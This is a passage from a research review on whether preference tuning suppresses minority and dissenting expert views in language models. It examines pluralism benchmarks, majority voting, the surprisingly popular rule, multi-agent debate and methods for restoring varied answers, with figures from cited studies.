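Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested how well single answers represent different views by asking people who hold those views. About 1,200 Americans each answered three of 60 questions on politics and values. For each question, they wrote their own opinion, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well replies from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

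The models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average. Together, the eight models covered 69%, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them represented it. So a single reply usually leaves many people feeling unrepresented, and asking several models only partly solves the problem. Newer models were not clearly better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They estimated coverage of 33% for GPT-5.1 and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 36% for the older o4-mini.

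These scores probably understate how many views the replies mentioned. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints, perhaps because an even-handed summary doesn't satisfy people who have taken a side. Some viewpoints also had very few supporters. On conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of the participants held one of those two. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by their number of supporters, average coverage was 48%. They also excluded questions that required specialized knowledge, so the benchmark can't show whether models cover the views of dissenting economists better or worse than those of dissenting voters.

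### Scoring an answer for expert positions

A tester can measure coverage of expert disagreements by replacing the public's viewpoints with recorded expert positions. The tester should draw the list of positions from a survey or the field's literature, and finish it before reading any of the model's answers. Each entry needs a one-sentence statement of the position, the share of experts who hold it (if known), and the best argument for it in a form its supporters would accept.

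The question to the model should be neutral. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models covered fewer perspectives once a user had revealed a belief. The tester should sample a few dozen full-length answers and score how each answer treats every position: whether it mentions the position, whether it gives the best argument for it, and how much credence it gives it. A simple scale for credence is "dismissed", "unlikely", "open" and "favoured".

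Here is how three possible answers would score on continental drift, if the question were about the evidence in the 1920s.

| Answer | Mentions drift? | Gives its best argument? | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The continents have always been where they are." | No | No | None |
| "The continents are fixed. Wegener's claim that they drift is a fantasy." | Yes | No | Dismissed |
| "Most geologists think the continents are fixed. Wegener argues that they drifted, because similar fossils and rocks lie on both sides of the Atlantic, but nobody knows what could have moved them." | Yes | Yes | Open |

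Counting mentions would score the second and third answers equally. But the second only mentions Wegener's view and gives no reason to take it seriously. Some minority views deserve low credence, but a reader who has seen the best argument for a view can at least judge whether dismissing it is justified.

If an answer also states what share of experts hold a position, the tester should record that figure separately from credence and compare it with the survey.

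An answer shouldn't score higher just for listing more positions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of an answer's positions that people hold. If experts hold four positions and an answer lists six, three of which match, its coverage is 75% (three of four) and its validity is 50% (three of six).

A language model can do the scoring, but the tester should check many of its results by hand. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of arguments from several perspectives, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. Minority expert views are likely to appear in concessions, such as "although some researchers favour B, the evidence points to A". Models may also confuse a subject with an opinion about it. In book reviews, *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*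 (2026) found that models were much better at covering the aspects of a book that people discussed than at covering people's perspectives on those aspects.

Comparing a base model with a tuned one also requires accounting for answer length. Llama 2 Chat wrote about as much in one answer as its base model did in eleven. If each base answer has a 10% chance of presenting B, eleven of them have a 69% chance of presenting it at least once. Chat would therefore have to present B in 69% of its answers to match the base model over the same amount of text, but in only 10% to match it for someone who reads a single reply. It makes sense to report both comparisons, separately for mentions of B and for its best argument. Tuning could make more users aware of B while showing fewer of them the best argument for it, for example if mentions rose from 10% to 80% of replies but the best argument fell from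 8% to 2%.

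## Testing whether minority answers are right and can be picked out

When tuning removes a minority answer or moves it into a longer reply, the loss matters only if the answer is right often enough and someone can tell when to trust it. Researchers have tested both conditions on questions with answer keys, mostly in science and mathematics. In these tests, the "minority" is either a rare answer among one model's samples or a model that several others outvote. None of the tests recorded how many experts held each position, so they show how reliable rare samples are but provide much less evidence about minority expert views.

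### How the wrong answers divide

In a majority vote, a correct answer's chances depend on how the wrong answers divide. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question 20 times and gets it right 8 times. Nine of the 20 answers, drawn at random, then go to a vote. The correct answer wins 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

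In the first case, the correct answer needs at least five of the nine votes. Of the 167,960 ways to draw nine answers from 20, only 34,420 include five or more correct ones. In the second case, two correct votes are enough, because no wrong answer can get more than one. Even with a single correct vote, all nine answers tie, and the correct one wins one time in nine.

The nine votes include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time in both cases, so pass@9 doesn't distinguish them. A log that marks each answer only as right or wrong doesn't either, so a tester who wants to study voting has to save the actual answers. The number of options also matters because with four options, wrong answers can split at most three ways, and even a 4-4-4 split gives the correct answer only about a 70% chance of winning.

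The correct answer makes up 40% of the samples throughout this example, but it is a minority answer only when the wrong answers agree. When they all differ, it is the most frequent.

### How often voting discards the right answer

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question about 64 times at temperature 0.7. Compared with taking one sample at random, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

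These are essentially the questions where the right answer appeared but was outvoted, as often happened on TruthfulQA. Voting still raised average accuracy on GPQA Diamond slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it helps a lot on the smaller number of questions where the right answer is the most common.

Many of Llama's correct minority answers were probably luck. The questions had four options, so a model choosing letters at random would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 64 attempts, and Llama's 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The results are therefore weak evidence that voting discards a great deal of knowledge.

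High agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When at least 75% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Bahuguna also checked whether confidence was higher in correct samples than in incorrect ones, measuring it by the probabilities Qwen gave to the option letters when it stated its answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the most frequent answer, Qwen typically favored its chosen letter over the next most likely one by odds of at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the model settles on an answer during its reasoning, so almost no uncertainty is left to measure when it states the answer.

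Across the whole benchmark, the odds exceeded about 22,000 to one in 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones. But Bahuguna found no clear difference between correct and incorrect samples for the same question, so this measure of confidence would not help someone choose between A and B on one question.

Larger models settle on wrong answers too. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, analysed 5,300 runs of three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to one question in each run. The most frequent answer was wrong in 1,322 of the 2,650 runs on GPQA Diamond and in 1,878 of the 2,650 runs on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both counts include runs in which none of the 50 answers was right. When agreement was high, the most frequent answer was right between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on the group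 of runs.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a fixed preference for certain wrong answers could explain this agreement. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They simulated new runs by drawing answers independently in those proportions, then compared how often wrong answers agreed in the simulated and real runs. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. In a second experiment with five open models, the simulation reproduced all of the agreement. The GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people who wrote their own prompts, and differences between those prompts may explain the agreement that the simulation did not reproduce.

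Fifty samples from one model are more like one opinion repeated 50 times than 50 separate opinions. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more certain to win a vote among the samples.

### What overriding the vote gains and costs

A method that replaces the most frequent answer can introduce errors as well as correct them. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) call a change from wrong to right a "rescue" and a change from right to wrong a "regression". The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions.

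They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and held a vote among 16 answers. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Picking the right answer every time it appeared would therefore have raised accuracy only to 87.7%. These questions aren't multiple choice, so a right answer is much less likely to be a lucky guess than on GPQA Diamond.

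Ma and Zhang then collected eight new attempts at each question and overrode the vote only if enough of those attempts gave the same alternative answer. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the eight new attempts | At least 5 agree | All 8 agree |
|---|---|---|
| The same model reasoning again | +0.7 | 0 |
| Programs written by the same model and run on a computer | +2.1 | +1.7 |
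| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | +0.5 |

Requiring five programs to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six eliminated the regressions and reduced the rescues only to 2.59. With five required, a more accurate model produced 9.04 rescues and about 0.45 regressions per 100 cases. All these methods generate new answers, so a rescue doesn't necessarily recover a minority answer from the original 16.

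The gains from letting a more accurate model override a weaker one are also of limited use, because it makes more sense to ask the more accurate model directly. The weakest model scored 69.6% alone and 83.6% when the strongest could override it, but the strongest scored 84.0% without the weaker model by voting on the same eight attempts.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreements between models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and ended with a two-to-one split on 686 of them. The lone model was right in 175 of these splits, or 25.5%. The share ranged from 14.0% on a pronoun-reference test to 47.0% on commonsense questions.

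They compared several ways of deciding when to side with the lone model.

| Rule | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes overturned | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the lone model | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| Ask GPT-4o to judge the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Use a small trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The first row probably overstates the harm because it counts the majority as right in all 511 remaining splits, although both sides can be wrong when a question has more than two possible answers. The GPT-4o judge corrected more errors than the classifier, but still lowered accuracy because it overturned so many right answers.

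The classifier used 22 features of each debate, such as how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the lone model had found a mistake. It worked best on school mathematics, where it made 11 correct changes and no wrong ones. On commonsense questions, it made three correct changes and two wrong ones. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same questions they reported results on, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain fell to 1.08 points.

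Auditing the reasoning in more detail can recover more of the right answers that lose a vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a system that examines the evidence separating the competing answers. When the majority was wrong and a minority answer was right, the system chose the right answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K's school math problems and 82% on AMC competition problems. An ordinary LLM judge chose the right answer in only 7% of such cases on GSM8K.

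The audit also got wrong about 3% of the questions that the majority had answered correctly on GSM8K, and about 8% on AMC. Among cases where either the majority or the minority is right, it therefore improves on voting if the minority is right more than about 4% of the time on GSM8K or 9% on AMC. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that another system, which combines answers from several agents, recovered 22% to 41% of the right answers that a vote had rejected. Showing a benefit also requires the number of right answers the system lost, because always trusting the minority would recover many of the rejected right answers too.

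All these methods work best when someone can find the faulty step in an argument. That is often possible in school mathematics, but specialists in an open dispute may have read each other's arguments for years and still disagree.

### The surprisingly popular rule

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that can find a correct minority answer without checking the arguments. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

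Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of others to agree. The other 20% know the right answer but realize that most people don't, so they predict that 80% will say yes.

The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% say yes, so "yes" is less popular than predicted. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule chooses it.

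This works because the informed minority expects to be outvoted. If those 20% assumed everyone else knew about Harrisburg and predicted only 10% for "yes", the average prediction would be 78%. "Yes" would then get more votes than predicted, so the rule would choose the wrong answer.

However, a minority that knows it is outnumbered can still be wrong. Suppose 5% of physicists believe in the ether and correctly expect 95% to reject it, while the other physicists expect 99% to reject it. The average prediction for belief in the ether is about 1.2%. The actual figure is 5%, so the rule counts the ether as surprisingly popular and chooses it. The mathematical guarantee excludes such cases because it applies only when respondents report their beliefs honestly, predict others' answers without bias, and include some people with access to the truth. A tester applying the rule to a field of experts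 would need some reason to think that the majority wasn't just underestimating the number of dissenters.

### How the rule performed with language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the rule on five tuned open models, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B. The questions were all yes-or-no or true-or-false. They included 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and 100 each from BoolQ (factual knowledge), Com2Sense (common sense), and Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training data ended).

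They drew 25 samples per question for each combination of model, prompt type and temperature (0.7 or 1). They prompted the models for an answer alone, an answer with a confidence score, or the percentage of language models that would say yes. They also pooled the five models' answers to get 125 votes per question.

They compared majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule with three other rules: choosing the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by predicted popularity. The table averages some of the results for individual models at temperature 1. The Com2Sense figures leave out Gemma.

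| Benchmark | Single sample | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 19.3% |
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| Com2Sense | 63.7% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| Predict-the-Future | 50.7% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 50.5% |

No rule consistently did better than a single sample. On Predict-the-Future, all of them performed at about chance. The gains on BoolQ were well within the margin of error for 100 questions.

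The large drop on Com2Sense is suspicious. GPT-oss-20B was right in 62.5% of single samples, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of questions. If both figures came from the same samples, the model would have to be right at least 39% of the time on the questions its majority vote got wrong, even if it was always right on the rest. That is possible, but a difference in prompts or in how the researchers read the replies seems more likely.

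The most striking result comes from Humanity's Last Exam. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reversed the surprisingly popular rule and chose the answer it rejected, they were right 80% of the time, or on 28 of the 35 questions. On the other benchmarks, the reversed rule did no better than chance. They conclude that the rule's signal can point towards the truth on one set of questions and away from it on another, so nobody can rely on it without an answer key. (An appendix says that the ordinary rule produced large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but this contradicts the main text and the per-model results.)

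The 80% probably has more to do with the benchmark than with a hidden minority. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had failed. When a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, the other answer is right, so this selection favors any rule that reverses a model's answer. Reversing the ordinary majority vote would have been right 71% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. A tester can't rely on reversal for a new question without already knowing that the models are wrong.

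In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical explanation for why the ordinary surprisingly popular rule performs poorly. They estimate how popular an answer should be from how often different models agree, without asking the models for predictions. If accurate models usually agree with one another, one vote for the right answer makes other votes for it less surprising. The rule then discounts those votes, although they are good evidence. The researchers prove that majority voting gives the right answer a larger average lead than the surprisingly popular rule does, provided that each model is at least as accurate as guessing and the models' errors on a question are independent once the right answer is known.

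They also propose an "inverse" rule, which counts the votes for each answer and subtracts the number expected if the other models had answered differently. This rule differs from the reversal that scored 80%. With four fairly strong models, it raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 89.3% to 90.0%. On questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, it scored 18.7%, compared with 17.2% for majority voting.

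Weighting each model by its estimated accuracy worked better on those harder questions and scored 24.8%. If a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, the best weight for its vote is:

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

On a two-option question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One of the better models should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones, as long as their errors are independent. Its record on other questions is the reason to trust it over the majority. The same calculation could apply to economists, since the Clark Center publishes their votes by name. It gives no reason to favour a rare answer among repeated samples from one model, because they all have the same record and so get equal weight.

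### Is there an informed minority inside a model?

The people who know about Harrisburg have information that others lack, but samples from one model all come from the same weights, and different models have learned from much of the same text. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that models therefore share mistakes, leaving few informed dissenters for a voting rule to pick out.

The researchers collected 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. When a model's most frequent answer was wrong, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong answers. That is close to the unfavourable case in the voting example, where all 12 wrong answers agree. On 53% of the MATH questions that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 in the main experiment changed the most frequent answer only 2.9% of the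 time.

They also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still made similar choices, with correlations as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so models must have other tendencies in common. It is less clear how much these tendencies affect answers to real questions.

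The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was right. A model may therefore be able to predict which answer will win a vote without having any useful information about whether a losing answer is correct.

This is good evidence against using the surprisingly popular rule on these tuned models. It is weaker evidence that they contain no informed minority, because the researchers requested votes and predictions in separate prompts, so we can't tell how a sample that made a given prediction would have voted. To link the two, a tester could ask the model to answer and then ask, in the same conversation, how many other samples would agree. If samples that answer B predict that most others will disagree, while samples that answer A predict that nearly all will agree, the model shows the pattern the rule needs. The tester would still need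 an answer key to check whether B was right more often when this pattern appeared.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether preference tuning removed an informed minority or whether there never was one. Running the same test before and after tuning would help, but it may reveal little, because in well-calibrated base models, like those Nakkiran and colleagues tested, rare answers are right only about as often as they appear.

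### Teams that compromise with their best member

When models discuss a question before answering, they can lose the right answer even if they never vote. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models hold four rounds of discussion before a randomly chosen member gave the team's answer.

One task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon. The researchers made one model the team's expert by giving it NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. The team's ranking error was on average 79% higher than the expert's error when working alone. Telling the team which member was the expert didn't help, as the team's error was then 82% higher than the expert's. In one discussion, the expert declined to move a portable heating unit up the list because the astronauts' spacesuits already controlled their temperature. Another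 model suggested eighth place as a compromise.

Teams that compromised more tended to fall further behind their expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on a task about choosing a student president. Teams whose other members deferred to the expert did better. Pappu and colleagues also compared teams of two, four and eight, and found that the gap between team and expert grew with team size. These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both old and fairly weak models.

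Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were tested in teams on five standard benchmarks. The teams' scores were 8.1% to 37.6% lower than the share of questions that at least one member had answered correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one member was right on 46.5% of questions, but the team was right on 29.0%.

This comparison is harsh on the teams because the "expert" for each question is picked based on who answered it correctly, so a member that guessed right counts as an expert. The gaps were 8% to 38% when teams didn't know who the expert was, and 4% to 25% when they were told. The paper's conclusion wrongly gives the larger range for teams that knew.

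One advantage of compromise was that the team's results hardly got worse when the researchers instructed a member to sabotage the ranking tasks. But a team that gives little weight to any one member would also ignore a lone dissenter who is right, as Wegener was about continental drift.

Pappu and colleagues suggest that preference tuning makes models so agreeable that they fail to defer to an expert. They acknowledge that they did not compare tuned models with their base versions, so this is a guess. Anyone hoping to preserve dissent by having several models discuss a question should at least save each model's answer before the discussion starts.

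### Testing answers that experts hold

Many of the rare answers in these tests are probably mistakes that no expert would defend, so we can't use the 25.5% success rate of lone models in debates to estimate how often dissenting experts are right.

A tester could take disputes that have since been resolved and sample answers from a model trained only on text from before the resolution. For each answer, the tester would record how often the model gave it, what share of experts held it at the time, and whether it proved right. The tester could then compare rare answers that some experts held with equally rare answers that no expert held. If the first group were right more often, expert support would be a useful sign of which rare answers to check.

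Such a test would need many disputes. If 5% of minority expert views turned out to be right, 200 disputes with one minority view each would contain about ten correct ones. If a model's rare answers included the minority view in half of the disputes, there might be five correct views to study, which is too few to compare ways of picking them out.

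## Bringing minority views back into a model's answers

Changing the sampling settings, rewriting the prompt, or retraining the model are ways to try to get minority expert views from a tuned model more often. Each can make answers more varied. Researchers have rarely checked whether the extra answers match views that real people hold, and nobody seems to have compared them with a recorded split among specialists.

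### Why a higher temperature recovers little

Raising the sampling temperature can bring back a minority answer without extra training or compute. In the running example, tuning with β = 0.1 cut B from 10% to 0.19% when 60% of raters preferred A. If a single token decides between the two answers, a temperature of 2 raises B to 4.2%, and a temperature of about 2.85 restores the full 10%. Longer answers usually become incoherent at temperatures well below 2.85.

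Small increases in temperature add little variety to the answers of a model that has become very sure of them. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) compared a base and a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B at playing games. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the base model's entropy by 0.73 and the fine-tuned model's by only about 0.09. The formula predicts something like this, since an answer with a probability of 0.19% at temperature 1 would almost never appear at either 0.3 or 0.8.

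Raising the temperature can give a model's answers the right amount of variety, but they may still be the wrong answers. According to *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), an OLMo model matched the entropy of its training text at a temperature of about 1.9, but more of its output at that setting fell outside the range of real continuations. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports that a temperature of 1.5 lowered a small model's quality by 0.81 points out of 10. Voting among the more varied answers recovered only 0.17 points, which could be due to chance.

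### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, a model writes several answers in one reply and states a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues, who also measured raters' preference for typical text, designed the prompt. It tells the model to sample five answers, either from the full distribution or from its "tails", where each answer has a probability below 0.10.

They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to a prompt, so it answers "Name a US state" with a single state, such as California, but answers a request for a distribution with a spread of states that should resemble the one it learned in pretraining. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for such a distribution ten times, and the average percentages were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

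Verbalized sampling also recovered much of the variety that training had removed from poems. On a measure of variety in meaning, the base model behind Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it was about 30% after DPO, two-thirds of the base model's score. But a model that writes five poems in one reply can make each one different from those before it, so it could score well with poems that the base model would rarely have written.

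Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities clearly helped with poems and stories, but for jokes a plain list achieved nearly all the improvement. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for probabilities made little difference or made results worse on simple questions with many valid answers. GPT-4o, allowed up to 100 answers, covered 92.8% of the valid ones when asked only for all answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

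Zhang and colleagues report that nearly all the answers were still correct on 40 questions like the one about states. Each question had at least 20 correct answers, so a model could vary its answers without making mistakes. An expert dispute may have only one correct answer, in which case the same prompt could add mostly errors.

Nobody seems to have tried the method on expert disagreements. Even if it works as intended, it recovers how often each view appears in the training text, not how many specialists hold it. If the prompt asks for five answers but specialists hold only three positions, the other two answers will be duplicates or views that no specialist holds. A tester should compare the list with the recorded positions and report validity as well as coverage.

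The stated probabilities are only a rough guide to which answer is right. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 gave either one answer or four candidate answers with probabilities. Giving four answers improved its calibration on science questions and TruthfulQA but worsened it on trivia.

### Asking for the dissenting case

A more direct prompt is "What is the strongest case against A, and which specialists make it?" This could bring out B's best argument even if the model almost never gives B as its own answer. Nobody seems to have measured how often the model's case matches one that real dissenters make. In Kim and colleagues' debate study, diversified prompts recovered about half of people's main arguments, which is some evidence that such requests help.

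More general requests seem to achieve less. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 questions from real users, on subjects such as religion and economic systems, to seven models. Another model extracted the opinions from each reply, and Yao measured how widely those opinions were spread in meaning. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect. In simulated group discussions, telling the participants to seek disagreement produced more opinions than a neutral instruction did, but no wider spread. Asking a follow-up question, such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?", increased the spread in every model.

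A cooperative model asked for the strongest objection may write a persuasive case against something that no specialist disputes. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect when their first answers differed. The debates corrected more answers than they made wrong, but one model tended to sound more convincing to non-experts even when it was wrong. A tester can include some settled questions as a control. If the model's objections look equally strong on those, their strength doesn't show whether a real dispute exists. The tester can also look up the specialists and papers that the model names.

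### Giving the model an expert persona

Personas take more calls to the model but appear to increase variety more. In Yao's tests, a one-sentence occupation such as "You are an elementary school teacher" widened the spread of opinions about 2.5 times as much as assigning personality traits, the best low-cost alternative. Adding age, race and other details did not consistently help and reduced the spread in some models.

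These results may not apply to expert disputes. Yao's extraction step discarded factual statements, so the study measured value judgements rather than claims about, for example, what causes a disease. It also measured the range of opinions, not how many people hold each one.

*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas don't reliably make models more accurate either. The researchers gave models instructions such as "You are a world-class physics expert" before difficult academic questions. Personas from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy.

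Personas can also misrepresent who holds a view, as when GPT-5.1 assigned theism almost only to specialists in the philosophy of religion. A tester can avoid this by stating the position in the prompt, for example "You are a geologist who thinks the continents move", but the reply then shows only how well the model can defend a minority view it was given.

### Rewarding variety during training

Retraining costs far more than a new prompt and requires access to the model's weights. Slocum and colleagues keep ordinary preference data but change the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It rewards the model for keeping its answers varied, and it charges the model for answers that the starting model considers unlikely. RLHF and DPO control both with the single number β. Soft Preference Learning, their alternative, gives variety its own number, α, and maximizes:

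Σ π(y) R(y) + αH(π) − βH(π, π₀)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log π₀(y), which is high when the model often gives answers that were unlikely before tuning. If α equals β, the two terms add up to the usual KL penalty. The best distribution is:

π(y) = π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(R(y)/α) / Z

In the running example with β = 0.1, B's share depends on α as follows.

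| α | B's share after tuning |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF or DPO) | 0.19% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 35% |

At α = 1, B's probability is close to 40%, the share of raters who prefer it, much as in Xiao and colleagues' preference matching. This restores the raters' split, which may differ from the experts'. If only 5% of raters prefer a theory that 30% of specialists hold, the method will still under-represent it.

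Doubling α has the same effect on B as a temperature of 2. The method's advantage appears in longer text, because it adjusts the probabilities of whole responses rather than of each token separately. Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. For all nine pairs, their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature. For six of them, it also beat DPO with sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens.

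They found that variety had drawbacks in mathematics. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, and more varied models did worse when they had a single attempt, which is what most users give them. On hard school problems, however, the method beat ordinary DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result.

Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α well below 1. They suggest that much disagreement among raters is noise, in which case favouring the majority removes some errors. That explanation is reasonable, but the method cannot distinguish a careless rater from a well-informed dissenter, which makes it difficult to preserve minority views.

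### Training on a known spread of opinion

If a survey has recorded what share of a group holds each view, training can target those shares directly. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called group distributional preference optimization (GDPO). The model first picks a belief, such as "very bad job", and then writes a response that expresses it. One part of the training matches the probabilities of the beliefs to the survey. The other applies DPO to the responses for each chosen belief, so the preferences of people with different views no longer conflict over the same response.

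The test used synthetic conversations based on international opinion polls. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between the poll answers and the beliefs Pythia-2.8B chose, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GDPO came closest in every country, but ordinary SFT on data with the right proportions achieved much of the benefit, and DPO then undid it. Shi and Haupt's experiment on philosophers lacked this comparison. The comparison makes it more plausible that DPO itself favours a single position, as they suspected, although the two studies used different models and data.

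The match is also weaker in the responses users read than in the beliefs the model chooses. For the United States, a GPT-4o judge found the chosen belief in only 58% of responses, compared with 47% for DPO. If the model chooses a minority belief but writes something else, it hasn't brought that view back. Pythia-2.8B is small and old, so a current model would probably follow its chosen belief more reliably.

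GDPO needs a set of explicit beliefs and the share of people who hold each one. In its current form, it also needs a separate model for each group. The PhilPapers survey and the Clark Center's polls could supply those shares for philosophers and economists. Of the methods tested so far, GDPO is the most clearly suited to restoring real expert proportions, but only on questions that experts have already been surveyed about.

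In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) try to teach models the general skill of matching a distribution. They collected more than 90 tasks in which answers vary, including surveys, individual preferences and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then gives several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's survey answers. The model learns to predict only the outputs. Early in each example it has seen few of them, so it predicts best by giving the possible answers realistic probabilities.

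They tested three model families with 8 to 14 billion parameters on datasets kept out of training. The table shows averages across the three families. The middle column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions, most of which came from people. The last column is the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts when the prompt contained only a task description.

| Model | Divergence | Different valid answers |
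|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Standard instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum tuning from the base model | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum tuning from the instruction-tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 |

Spectrum-tuned models matched the target distributions better than the base models in 10 of 21 tests, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The base models' count in the last column is low mostly because, with no examples to follow, they gave invalid answers.

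The last row is encouraging for anyone who has only a finished chat model, because retraining that model brought its distributions as close to the targets as training the base model did. This suggests that standard post-training hadn't permanently damaged the model's ability to represent a spread of answers. It doesn't show that any particular view survived, because the new training could have taught the model more about how opinions usually divide.

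The resulting models are worse general assistants than the standard instruction-tuned versions. They scored lower on ordinary benchmarks and often failed to follow requests such as "in five words". The human answers they were trained to match came mostly from the general public. A useful next test would be to add individual economists' votes to the training data, hold out some propositions, and check whether the model reproduces how the economists split on those.

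### Rare mistakes come back too

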